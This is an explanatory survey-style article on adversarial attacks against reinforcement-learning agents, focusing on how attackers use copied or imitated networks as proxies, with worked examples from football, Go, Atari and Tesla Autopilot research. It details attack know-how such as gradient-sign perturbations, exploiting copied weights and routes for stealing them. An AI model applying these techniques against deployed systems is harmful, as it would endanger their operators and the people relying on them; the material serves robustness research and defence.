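# Attacking a reinforcement-learning agent through a copy of its networks

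## How reinforcement-learning agents are attacked, and what a proxy is for

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what happened, and adjusts itself to collect a higher total over time. Such agents play board games above human level, steer simulated robots and, in research settings, control traffic lights. They also fail in ways that an opponent can provoke. Much of the research on these attacks gives the attacker a proxy, a model to study in place of the agent under attack, the victim. The proxy may be an exact copy of the victim's networks, a copy that the attacker can run but whose weights it cannot read, or an imitation built by watching the victim. Researchers disagree about how much of this access an attacker could realistically have.

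### The agent and its two networks

*Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) used Google Research Football, a simulated football game in which two agents play each other, each controlling a team of eleven.

The state is the full situation in the simulator at one moment. The observation is the part of it that reaches the agent: here, four grids of 72 by 96 cells that mark the left team, the right team, the ball and the active player. One set of grids shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so the agent receives the last four sets together, 110,592 numbers in all. It answers with an action, one of 19 available. The reward is 1 for a goal, minus 1 for conceding one, and 0.1 for each tenth of the pitch that the ball advances. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

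R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a goal 100 steps away adds about 0.37 to the return today.

An actor-critic agent has two neural networks. The policy network turns an observation into a probability for each action. The value network, or critic, estimates the return the agent will collect from the current state if it keeps following its current policy. Training improves both networks together. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.2, the agent passes left, and the return turns out to be 0.9. Because the return was 0.7 higher than predicted, the algorithm raises the probability of passing left in similar positions and raises the critic's prediction. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the actor-critic algorithm used to train many agents in this literature, also limits how far one update can shift the policy.

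The critic exists to help training. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) denies its attacker access to the critic because a deployed agent needs only its policy network. That reasoning fails for agents that look ahead before they move. KataGo, the Go program attacked in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), has one network with a policy output and a value output, and its search uses both.

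### Two families of attack

An observation perturbation changes what the victim perceives. The players and the ball stay where they are, but the attacker alters the observed numbers before they reach the victim's network, usually by at most a small amount ε each, and this causes the victim to make a poor pass. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, borrowed the technique from image recognition and used it to lower the scores of agents playing Atari games.

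Few real attackers can edit another agent's inputs. A rival driver, for example, can swerve but cannot change the pixels in another car's camera. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues therefore let their attacker control only the opposing player. They trained that player by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the victim lost. The resulting agent, called an adversarial policy, learns to make one particular victim fail and need not be good at the game itself. Wang and colleagues later applied the idea, first tested on simulated robots, to Go. More recently, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposed attackers that share the victim's environment but take no part in its task.

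The families of attack differ more in what the attacker manipulates than in how it learns. Reinforcement learning can train either a network that outputs perturbations or an opposing player, and Zheng and colleagues use one method for both.

### A frozen victim becomes part of the environment

In a two-player game the next state depends on what both players do. This would normally make the attacker's task awkward, because an opponent that learns keeps changing the problem. A frozen victim, one that no longer learns, does not. Gleave and colleagues fold its policy into the rules of the game. Write T for the probability that the simulator moves from state s to state s′ when the attacker plays a and the victim plays b, and π for the victim's policy. The attacker then faces these dynamics:

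T_attacker(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

Suppose that in some position the frozen football agent passes left with probability 0.8 and shoots with probability 0.2. If the attacker sends a defender left, the defender intercepts half of the passes and none of the shots, so the attacker wins the ball with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Because the agent is frozen, this probability is as fixed as the physics of the ball, and the attacker can learn it by trying the move many times. The two-player game has become a single-player learning problem, to which standard algorithms apply.

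The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same approach works for observation attacks. The environment produces an observation, the attacker modifies it, the victim acts on the modified version, and the environment moves to its next state. The attacker can treat everything after the modification, including the victim, as part of its own environment.

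All of this assumes that the victim's policy stays fixed. Gleave and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that operators of safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. This is true of some deployments, but if an agent keeps learning, the 0.8 in the example drifts and whatever the attacker learned about it goes out of date.

Gleave and colleagues also observe that an attacker who knows the rules of the game perfectly still does not know the dynamics it faces, because they depend on the victim's policy, π, which is unknown to it. The attacker has to learn these dynamics by playing. A proxy is appealing because it gives the attacker a stand-in for π in the formula.

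### What the attacker gets from a proxy

The most direct gain is gradients. A gradient gives, for every input number, the direction in which a small change most increases some quantity. The attacker chooses a loss J that grows as the network's preferred action becomes less likely, then shifts each input by ε in the direction that raises J:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Huang and colleagues used. It works because small shifts add up. If the football agent's network were linear, moving each of its 110,592 inputs by 0.001 in the harmful direction would change the output by about 111 times the size of an average weight. Real networks are not linear, but they often behave as if they were over surprisingly large regions. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. An attacker without the weights can estimate a useful direction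 by submitting altered inputs and comparing the outputs, which Schott and colleagues estimate takes hundreds to thousands of queries.

A proxy also predicts the victim's next action, which helps any attacker that plans ahead. A Go program normally searches ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. Wang and colleagues' adversary instead used the victim's own network to predict the victim's move at each of the victim's turns in the search.

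Value estimates help for a different reason. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, reversing the sign of the victim's forecast of its own return gives a rough forecast of the attacker's return. Casper and colleagues gave this number to their adversary so that it would not have to learn a critic from scratch. They also gave it the victim's internal activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output, because these carry information about how the victim represents the position.

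An attacker can also practice against a proxy. These matches take computing time but alert nobody, whereas a developer who hosts the victim can limit access or notice an unusual customer. The risk is that the attacker may learn to exploit mistakes that only the proxy makes.

### Levels of access

What an attacker can extract depends on what it holds. The levels run roughly from most to least.

| The attacker has | What that allows | Where a proxy would come from |
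|---|---|---|
| The weights (white-box access) | Reading parameters and activations, computing exact gradients | The victim's networks, copied |
| A runnable copy (gray-box access) | Running the network on any input, without reading its weights | The sealed copy itself |
| Queries | Sending chosen inputs to a victim that somebody else hosts | A model fitted to the answers |
| Observed behaviour | Recording what the victim perceived and did, without choosing the inputs | A model fitted to the record |
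| The environment alone | Training an agent of its own on the same task | That agent |

An attacker who can run a copy of a model may still have only query access to it. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), treats a model sealed in secure hardware on the attacker's own machine as the extreme case of query access, with no limit on the number of queries. Ordinary queries are subject to rate limits and charges, and they may arouse suspicion. They also vary in how much they return. A service that reports the probability of every move a game-playing agent could make reveals far more than one that reports only the move chosen.

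The two lowest levels also do not form a strict ranking. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that imitation needs records of observations paired with actions, while training a substitute from scratch needs the environment in which the victim learned. An attacker may have the records without the environment, or the environment without the records. An attacker with neither cannot build a proxy in these ways and needs some other guide to what will do harm.

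### Knowledge, power to alter, and contact

The table above ranks attackers mostly by what they can find out. What an attacker can change and how often it may interact with the victim before the attack matter as much. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists an attacker's knowledge and capabilities separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and Zheng and colleagues also separate them. Prior interaction with the victim is more often left unstated or included under knowledge or capabilities.

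In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) show why it is useful to separate an attacker's knowledge from its access. Their victim sets the lights at a junction using reports about queuing vehicles. Their attacker sees only the traffic on one approach and the publicly visible signal phases, yet it can insert false reports into the controller's input. They describe it as "weak in knowledge, not in access". Ranking attackers by knowledge alone would place this one near the bottom, even though its access makes it dangerous.

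Set side by side, the assumptions in five works follow no common scale:

| Work | Knows about the victim | Can alter | Contact before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | Its actions, nothing internal | The moves of the opposing player | Unlimited |
| Huang and colleagues, first black-box variant | Its training environment, algorithm, settings and architecture, but not its weights | The victim's observations, within a bound | None |
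| Casper and colleagues, football | Its action probabilities, value estimates and activations | The moves of the opposing team | Possibly limited |
| Saleh and colleagues | The signal phases, and the traffic on one approach | Reported queues on that approach, upwards only | Two episodes of watching |
| Andam and colleagues, stricter variant | The number of agents, and the size and range of their observations | The agents' observations, within a bound | None |

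Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker differs from those in earlier work on adversarial policies in two columns of the table. It has more knowledge and may get less practice. The attacker in the last row can tamper with the agents' observations but cannot read them.

The first two rows also show that "black-box" has been used in two senses. Huang and colleagues use it for an attacker that has no access to the victim's network but has the simulator and the full training recipe, except for the random numbers from which training began. (In a second variant, the attacker also lacks the algorithm and its settings.) Gleave and colleagues use it for an attacker that can play against the victim as many times as it likes but cannot see inside its network. Neither attacker is simply weaker than the other, because keeping the training recipe secret hampers only the first and limiting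 the number of matches hampers only the second.

Recent papers have applied "black-box" even more broadly. *SEBA* (2025) combines it with the assumption that extensive interaction is infeasible, and *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) attacks from recorded demonstrations and sends the victim no queries while it builds its models or searches for perturbations. "Gray-box" is also used inconsistently. Wang and colleagues use it for a network that the attacker can run but not read, whereas *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the wider field, uses it for several kinds of partial knowledge. These differences matter when attacks are compared. Suya and colleagues found papers that claimed to beat older attacks after giving those attacks less information than their own, and some of the claims no longer held once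 both sides had the same information.

### Four views of the attacker

Researchers take four broad positions on what access to assume an attacker has. Some assume the attacker has the victim's weights, since a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker should also hold against a less informed one. Others assume only that the attacker can run the victim, as anyone who can buy or download the system can, and this is enough to simulate the victim's replies. A third group holds that watching the victim is enough, because a proxy learned from its behaviour will share enough of its weaknesses for attacks to transfer, meaning that attacks made against the proxy will also work on the victim. A fourth group holds that no proxy is necessary, because an attacker can practise on the victim directly or find a weakness so plain that exploiting it requires no model of the victim.

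The views differ on how closely the proxy must match the victim for an attack developed on the proxy to succeed against the victim, and on how long the proxy stays useful once the victim changes through retraining, a patch or continued learning. The case for copying the weights is strongest if small mismatches ruin an attack, while the case for learned proxies depends on rough agreement being good enough. Changes to the victim may favour learned proxies, because an attacker who learned by watching can observe the new version, whereas copied weights match only the version they were taken from.

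## What an exact copy requires and who can obtain one

An exact copy gives the same outputs as the victim whenever both receive the same inputs. Having the network's weights is not enough to guarantee this, because the agent's action also depends on the code that prepares the input, any state kept from earlier steps, and the rule that selects an action from the network's scores. An attacker who has every weight but gets one of these wrong can still mispredict the victim's action.

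### What surrounds the weights

| Component | What it does | What happens if the copy lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Fixes how the weights connect | The weights do not run, or they compute something else |
| Input preprocessing | Crops, rescales or recodes the raw data | The network receives numbers unlike those in its training |
| Normalisation statistics | Put all inputs on a common scale | Some inputs count for too much and others for too little |
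| Frame stack | Supplies the last few observations together | The copy cannot tell which way things are moving |
| Recurrent state | Carries a running memory of the episode | The copy reacts as if the episode had just begun |
| Action rule | Picks an action from the scores | The copy ranks the actions correctly but may play a different one |
| Search settings | Fix how far the agent looks ahead | The copy plays like a weaker or stronger agent |

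The architecture is often the easiest part to recover. An attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights, according to a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting the weights of large AI models. For example, a 256 by 512 grid of weights probably connects a layer of 256 units to one of 512. Operations that have no weights can't be inferred this way, so the attacker has to guess them or find the code.

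Preprocessing is harder to reconstruct because it is ordinary software, and there can be a lot of it. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes the steps between a car's cameras and the neural networks that detect rain and lane markings. These networks are not reinforcement-learning agents, but a policy that steered from camera images would need similar steps. The camera produces images of 1,280 by 960 pixels, with 16 bits per pixel. Tesla's software trims a few lines from each image, compresses the range of brightness and passes the result to a network. Tesla had reworked the brightness step since an earlier version, so a copy that used the old code would give its network different inputs for the same road. Tesla had also converted the network's 32-bit arithmetic to 8-bit integers for speed, and a copy running at the original precision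 could rank two nearly equal options differently.

The network in KataGo, a Go program, receives the stones, the history of moves, and hand-built features such as a map of stones that an opponent could capture in a ladder, a long forced chase. A picture of the board is therefore not enough to reproduce its output. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) attacked an agent that directs an army in the strategy game StarCraft II. Its network takes an image of the map, 287 other numbers, a mask of the actions currently allowed, and a code for the group of units it should command next. The agent commands its groups in turn, so a copy given the wrong code would, for example, issue orders for the tanks while the victim was moving its aircraft.

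### A copy without the normalisation statistics

Many agents rescale each input before the network sees it. They subtract the input's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both measured during training:

z = (x − mean) / deviation

Some training libraries save the means and deviations in a separate file from the weights, so an attacker who copies only the weights can miss them.

A victim's policy might pick action A if z₁ − z₂ is positive and action B otherwise, where z₁ and z₂ are its two normalized inputs. Suppose the means used for normalization are 10 and 0, and the standard deviations are 2 and 1. For the observation (12, 3), the first input becomes (12 − 10) / 2 = 1 and the second becomes (3 − 0) / 1 = 3. The score is 1 − 3 = −2, so the victim picks B. A copy without these statistics computes 12 − 3 = 9 from the raw numbers and picks A by a wide margin.

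The error also affects ordinary observations. Suppose the two inputs are independent and normally distributed with these means and standard deviations. The victim then picks A half the time, while the copy almost always picks A because the first raw input is nearly always far larger than the second. Action agreement, the share of states in which the two choose the same action, is therefore about 50%, no better than chance, even though their weights are identical.

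An attack built on this copy can strengthen the victim's preference for the action it already favors. At (12, 3) the copy prefers A, so an attacker using the fast gradient sign method changes the inputs to lower the score. With shifts of 1.4, the first input falls to 10.6 and the second rises to 4.4. The victim's true score falls from −2 to −4.1, so it prefers B more strongly. An attacker who had the statistics would know that the victim already prefers B and would raise the score instead, by shifting the inputs to (13.4, 1.6). The true score would be 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1, and the victim would switch to A.

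The attacker may be able to repair the copy by recording a few thousand observations from the same task, which give a fair estimate of the means and deviations. The repaired copy would not be exact, but in this example it would disagree with the victim only when the score was close to zero.

### Memory of earlier steps

Casper and colleagues' football agent takes the last four snapshots of the pitch as input. A copy that joins the match late lacks the three earlier snapshots, so its first few outputs may differ from the victim's. After three more steps, it has all four and matches the victim.

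A recurrent network is less forgiving. It keeps a set of numbers, the recurrent state h, and updates them at every step from their previous values and the new observation x:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The state h can depend on everything since the episode began, though some networks retain information for only a few steps. An attacker who starts the copy partway through an episode has to guess h and cannot easily tell when the guess has stopped mattering. It is therefore safest to feed the copy every observation from the start. If the attacker is also altering the victim's observations, the copy's state must be updated with the altered versions, because those determine the victim's state.

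### From scores to a move

Many policies choose actions at random, using probabilities that the network gives. An exact copy reveals those probabilities but not which action the victim will draw. If the football agent passes left with probability 0.8 and shoots with probability 0.2, an attacker who always predicts the pass is right 80% of the time. An attacker who instead predicts by drawing at random from the copy is right only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. No attacker can beat 80% with the network alone, but one who also had the state of the victim's random-number generator could reproduce the draw.

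How much an exact copy helps an attacker depends on how random the victim is. If the victim always plays its most likely action, the copy predicts that action exactly. Casper and colleagues trained their victims in two stages and penalised randomness in the second, which makes the victims easier to predict. Dabholkar and colleagues' StarCraft agent samples its actions instead of always playing the most likely one.

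Agents that search before acting take more computation to imitate. KataGo explores possible continuations before each move, and its budget is set in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. To imitate it fully, the attacker must run a complete search with the same budget and settings every time the attacker's own search reaches one of the victim's turns. Wang and colleagues built this version and found it impractical at large budgets, because it multiplies the attacker's work by the number of victim visits. An attacker with 600 visits facing a victim with 4,096 would need about 2.5 million evaluations per move. Even then, the predicted move can differ from the real one because the search is partly random.

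Wang and colleagues' faster simulation assumes that the victim plays directly from its policy network, without searching. Against a KataGo that used 8 visits, their first attack won 88% of games with the full simulation and 15% with the faster one. Their second attack lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures it. The faster simulation worked so well for this attack that the full one brought no improvement up to 128 victim visits, which made the victim's search settings nearly irrelevant. As a compromise, they also proposed training a copy of the victim's network to predict the moves the victim plays when it searches, though this requires the weights as a starting point.

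KataGo's play is partly random even without search. The program runs its network on rotated and reflected versions of the board and averages the outputs. It can use a random selection of the eight possible versions, which makes the probabilities themselves vary slightly between runs. Modelling this average accurately takes up to eight times as much computation and did not help the attackers.

A rule outside the network can matter far more. Wang and colleagues' first attack gets KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game while the attacker is ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. They then added a rule that prevents KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result. The attack lost all 1,000 games against this version, although the network's weights were the same. An attacker with a perfect copy of the network who did not know about the rule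 would have expected to win nearly all of them.

### What the copy must see, and when

Even with a complete copy, the attacker must give it the same input the victim receives. This is easy in Casper and colleagues' football matches, because both players observe the same state and the simulator waits for both before it moves on. The attacker can pass the state to the copy and read its probabilities, value estimate and activations before choosing an action. It is also easy in Go, where both players see the whole board and take turns. In a card game, the attacker would not know the victim's hand. A pedestrian does not see what a robot's camera sees, and would have to estimate it from another angle to use the copy.

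Papers that assume the attacker knows nothing about the network can still give it access to the environment's state. Zheng and colleagues describe a strict black-box attacker that knows neither the victim's architecture nor its weights but can obtain the environment's current state at every step. In tasks with a single agent, that includes the victim's own state. Someone who has stolen a robot's policy might not have that access.

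Time is the other constraint. If a robot's controller acts 50 times a second, the attacker has 20 milliseconds to capture the observation, run the copy and respond. Tencent Keen Security Lab's researchers had to send each test image to the car and wait at least a second for the result. A delay that long is tolerable when preparing an attack in advance, but too long for reacting to a fast victim at each step.

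These demands apply only to attacks that use the copy while the victim is running. Casper and colleagues' adversary takes the copy's outputs as part of its own input, so it cannot play as trained without receiving them during the game. Wang and colleagues' adversary also runs the victim's network during the game. An attacker could instead use the copy only beforehand, to find one fixed perturbation or to train an opponent that acts on its own observations alone.

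### The value network

An attacker who copies a policy may not get the value network, which the developer can keep on its own computers. Zheng and colleagues therefore assume that their attacker lacks it, and they apply the same reasoning to the reward. They criticise SA-RL, an earlier attack on simulated robots, for relying on the rewards from the victim's training, which may include detailed terms that the developer added to guide learning and that an outsider cannot see. Their own attacker uses a cruder signal, 1 if the victim completes its task and 0 if it does not, and learns to minimise it.

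This is a good argument about a policy that a developer ships by itself, but many agents are not built or released that way. A working copy of KataGo must include the value output, because the search depends on it. Dabholkar and colleagues' StarCraft agent uses one network to produce both the value estimate and the action scores, so whoever copies the whole network gets both unless the developer has removed the value output. Developers may also publish checkpoints, the files they save during training. A checkpoint meant for resuming actor-critic training must contain the critic, because the next update uses it.

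Removing the value output makes value estimates harder to obtain, but may not keep them from an attacker. In Casper and colleagues' football agents, the same final layer of activations feeds both the actions and the value estimate. An attacker who had that layer and a record of the victim's returns could probably fit a new value output to it. An attacker with a simulator and a reasonable guess at the reward could also run the copied policy many times from the same position and average the returns. This is slower, but it estimates the same quantity as the critic.

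It is also unclear how useful the estimates are. A critic learns from situations that arise in training, and a successful attack tends to lead the victim into unfamiliar ones. In Wang and colleagues' Go games, KataGo typically predicted that it had more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and often did not predict a loss until one move before its stones were captured. An attacker that inverted this forecast to estimate its own chances would have predicted a loss until it had almost won. The attacker's own value network, trained on these games, made less confident predictions, which changed more slowly.

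In the football experiments, Casper and colleagues always supplied value estimates together with action probabilities, so their results cannot show how much each contributed. An attacker that saw only the activations did about as well as one that saw everything. For attackers who can read a network's internals, the dispute over the critic may therefore matter less than the literature suggests.

### Developers, auditors and published weights

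The developer has every component in the table, along with the value network and the training records. Casper and colleagues accept that those with white-box access are more commonly developers looking for flaws in their own agents. Outside auditors get what the developer agrees to hand over. After a Tesla recall in 2023, the Software Freedom Conservancy, an advocacy group, complained that neither the US road-safety regulator nor the public had a right to review the safety of the company's software. If that is correct, even an official investigator could not count on getting a copy.

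Openly releasing a policy gives everyone white-box access to it, which puts them in nearly the same position as the developer. KataGo's weights, source code and training history are all public. Wang and colleagues point out that human players who meet a KataGo bot on a Go server can study its network and play it repeatedly while it stays the same. RAND observes that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once its developer has published it.

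Even so, public weights do not show how a particular operator runs them. A player who meets an unfamiliar KataGo bot has to work out which of the many released networks it uses, how many visits it gets per move, and whether the operator has added a rule like the one that defeated the passing attack. Operators can easily keep these details private, so a player who downloads the network in minutes may still lack an exact copy of the victim.

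### Buying the device that holds the model

A car or robot that makes its own decisions has to carry its policy on board, so anyone who buys one owns a copy in some sense, though they may not be able to extract all of it. Casper and colleagues support their case for white-box attackers with two claims that the evidence contradicts. They write that in 2019 licensing rules forced Tesla to open-source Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and that this let a laboratory at Tencent test the system easily.

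Tesla used Linux and BusyBox, free software whose licence requires anyone who distributes it to offer the source code. The Software Freedom Conservancy began pressing Tesla to comply in June 2013. *Congratulations to Tesla on Their First Public Step Toward GPL Compliance* (Kühn and Sandler, 2018) reports that Tesla published some of that code in May 2018, but the release was incomplete. MyBroadband's *Tesla releases source code* (2018) adds that it did not include the Autopilot software. Tesla's list of published self-driving code covers the operating-system image, the Linux kernel and the start-up firmware, but not the decision-making software or the trained weights.

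Researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab exploited vulnerabilities to gain full administrative control of the Autopilot computer in a Model S, then reverse-engineered its programs and watched them run. They found the layout of the rain-detecting network but did not obtain usable gradients, because part of the network existed only as compiled code and Tesla had converted its arithmetic to integers. They wrote that the network was "regarded as a black box".

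The researchers had close to gray-box access. They could replace the camera image just before it reached the network and read the network's output score. They used a search method that needs no gradients to alter an image so that the network's rain score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, and the wipers started on a dry windscreen. They had also tried estimating gradients and training a substitute network, but both were too slow because each query took a second or more.

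The car in the laboratory stood in for every other car with the same software. The researchers stress that their rain and lane attacks, once developed, do not require breaking into the target vehicle. They showed a picture on a screen to start the wipers, and placed small stickers on the road to lead the car towards the oncoming lane. This supports the assumption that a determined buyer can run the victim's network, but it is weaker evidence that the buyer can read it. In a later software release, Tesla fixed the vulnerability that had given the researchers control, so a buyer today would need to find another.

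### Insiders and thieves

RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full set of weights, so a developer can let employees run an agent through an interface that resists copying. An insider limited in this way has gray-box access but no copy of the weights to steal. The architecture is harder to protect, because many more engineers need to know it and it is small enough to memorize.

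In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examined how techniques and design knowledge leak from AI developers. They argue that a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how spreads through code, documents and conversation. The experts they consulted judged leaks through people and weak internal procedures highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. An attacker might therefore learn how a victim prepares its inputs from a conference talk or a careless employee, but still lack the weights, the only part the developer can lock away.

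Theft of weights does happen. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about language models from Meta and Mistral. The RAND report identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND also defined five levels of security. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that the first level stops amateurs, the third deals with cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and the fifth is for organisations that a state has made a priority target. The speaker put most leading AI laboratories between the second and third levels, but cautioned that this was a personal estimate and that the laboratories do not publish such information.

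These findings apply only partly to reinforcement-learning agents. RAND assumed models that take up terabytes and that customers reach over the internet. Moving terabytes is slow and conspicuous, which helps the defender. A policy with a million 32-bit weights takes up four megabytes and would be easy to miss in ordinary traffic. If the policy runs inside a product, the developer also cannot keep it only on a guarded server. But thieves have less reason to steal such a policy. RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, and few people would pay much for a traffic-light controller unless they planned to attack the junction.

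Stolen files may also be incomplete. Someone who takes the weights from a storage server may not get the preprocessing code, the normalisation statistics or the operator's search settings, which may be on other machines or only in the deployed product. A thief who takes the whole software package from a device is more likely to get everything needed to run the policy, but less likely to get the critic.

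## The case for assuming the attacker has the weights

Many researchers assume the attacker has an exact copy of the victim's networks, although few real attackers ever will. An attacker who has the weights can ignore them, so the best attack with the weights is at least as strong as the best attack without them. An agent that withstands the first will therefore also withstand the second. A developer who tests only against a weaker attacker is relying on the weights never being stolen or leaked.

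Developers can also run the stronger test because they already have the weights. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat white-box attacks as a way to measure how robust a robot's controller is. Casper and colleagues argue that such attacks mostly help defenders find faults to fix, because an agent's creators normally have its weights and outsiders normally do not. They add that an auditor with only black-box access may miss flaws that a white-box search would find.

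These arguments are in tension. The first matters because the weights may leak, but the defender keeps an advantage only while they don't. The first argument is also about the best possible attack, which nobody can compute for a network of realistic size. A developer has to run a particular attack instead, and a poorly designed one that uses the weights can do less damage than a well-designed one that doesn't.

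*Who Is the Strongest Enemy* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the best possible attack on an agent's observations. Any such attack makes the victim behave as if it had a different policy. If an attacker can make a football agent shoot whenever it would have passed, the agent in effect follows a policy of shooting. A limit ε on the perturbation restricts which policies the attacker can induce, and the strongest attacker picks the one with the lowest return. For a given ε, the victim's weights determine which policies can be induced, so an attacker without the weights has to guess.

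### Deriving the gradient attack

The fast gradient sign method is the simplest way to use a copied policy. It starts from a linear function, g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The attacker may add a perturbation η that changes each of the d inputs by at most ε, and the output then changes by w₁η₁ + … + w_d η_d. Each term depends on only one input, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. It raises the input where the weight is positive, lowers it where the weight is negative, and always uses the full ε:

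η = ε · sign(w), which changes the output by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

Close to a given input x, the loss J of a policy network is nearly linear too:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η · ∇ₓJ(x)

The gradient now plays the part of w, and the same argument gives η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x)).

The attacker still has to choose the loss J. Someone attacking an image classifier knows the correct label and can push the network away from it, but nobody labels the correct move in a game. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the victim plays well and treat its most likely action, a*, as the correct one, which gives J(x) = −log π(a* | x).

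Suppose the football agent passes with probability 0.8 and otherwise shoots. Let u be the network's score for the pass minus its score for the shot. The probability of a pass is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), so u is currently log 4, or about 1.39, and the attacker raises J by lowering u. If u depends on three inputs with slopes 3, −0.5 and 1, and ε is 0.4, the attacker lowers the first and third inputs by 0.4 and raises the second by 0.4. This reduces u by 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8, to −0.41. The probability of a pass falls to 0.40, so a shot becomes more likely than a pass.

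The calculation used only the signs of the slopes, so a proxy with slopes of 1, −2 and 0.3 would have produced the same perturbation. This is one reason attacks can work even when the proxy differs considerably from the victim.

The method needs an adjustment for deep Q-networks (DQN), which have no policy network. A DQN estimates the return from each possible action, called its Q-value, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Its choice changes in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues convert the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which takes the exponential of each value and divides by the total. They use these probabilities only to compute the perturbation, and the victim still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

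Another experiment limits the total change to εd, where d is the number of inputs, instead of limiting the change to each input to ε. Every perturbation that satisfies the per-input limit also satisfies the total limit, but the attacker can now also concentrate the change on the few inputs with the largest gradients. In Pong, the resulting perturbation drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed. The drawback for the attacker is that a person watching the screen could see the false ball.

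### The Atari experiments

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that played Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, A3C and TRPO. The last two learn a policy directly. A3C is an actor-critic method that learns from several copies of the game at once, and TRPO restricts how far each update can move the policy. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and kept at most three that came within 80% of the top score. Each network received the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Each result was an average over ten games.

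An attacker with the victim's own weights succeeded on every game and against every algorithm. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. Agents trained with DQN were generally the easiest to disrupt, particularly in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The attacker did the most damage when the limit was on the total change across all pixels, and needed to alter only a few of them.

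A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 256-level scale that ordinary images use. Huang and colleagues note that the altered and original images become identical once converted to that format. If the agent's software rounded its input to 256 levels just before the network, it would erase the perturbation. The attack is therefore limited to someone who can write changes directly into the numbers that the network reads.

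Huang and colleagues then computed the perturbations on one agent and applied them to another. A proxy trained with the victim's algorithm but from different starting weights produced a weaker attack than the victim's own network. A proxy trained with a different algorithm produced an even weaker attack, though in most games it still lowered the victim's score significantly, especially when ε was larger. But under the limit on total change, a proxy trained with a different algorithm did nearly as well as the victim's own network for most combinations of game and algorithm.

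The attacker with the weights did best, and people who hold this view can cite that as support. But the proxy and victim had much in common in the experiment. All three algorithms used the same architecture and image preprocessing, so even the least informed attacker had a network with the victim's architecture. Huang and colleagues also used only their better agents as proxies. For Seaquest with A3C, only one agent was good enough, so they could not test the effect of different starting weights.

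### Choosing when to strike

An attacker that alters every frame is more likely to be discovered than one that alters only a few. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used a copied value network to choose which frames to attack. At each step, they ran it on the unaltered frame and attacked only if its estimate was above 1.4. A high estimate usually means the agent is close to scoring, so a mistake then does more harm. They found this more efficient than attacking every frame. They also tried attacking every tenth frame, either leaving the frames in between unaltered or reusing the last perturbation on them.

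Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also attacked selectively. Across five Atari games, they reduced the victim's reward as much as attacking every step did, while attacking a quarter as often. In a second attack, they tried to steer the victim to a chosen state and succeeded more than 70% of the time.

The attacker would prefer to know how much the return differs between the best action and the worst, which a high value estimate does not quite measure. An agent one step from an open goal may score whichever way it shoots, in which case the estimate is high but an attack achieves nothing. A DQN's Q-values give the difference in return between actions directly, but a critic that estimates one number per state does not.

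A copied policy may reveal some of it. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) shows that when a policy is optimal, its probabilities follow a softmax of the action values Q:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / C_s)

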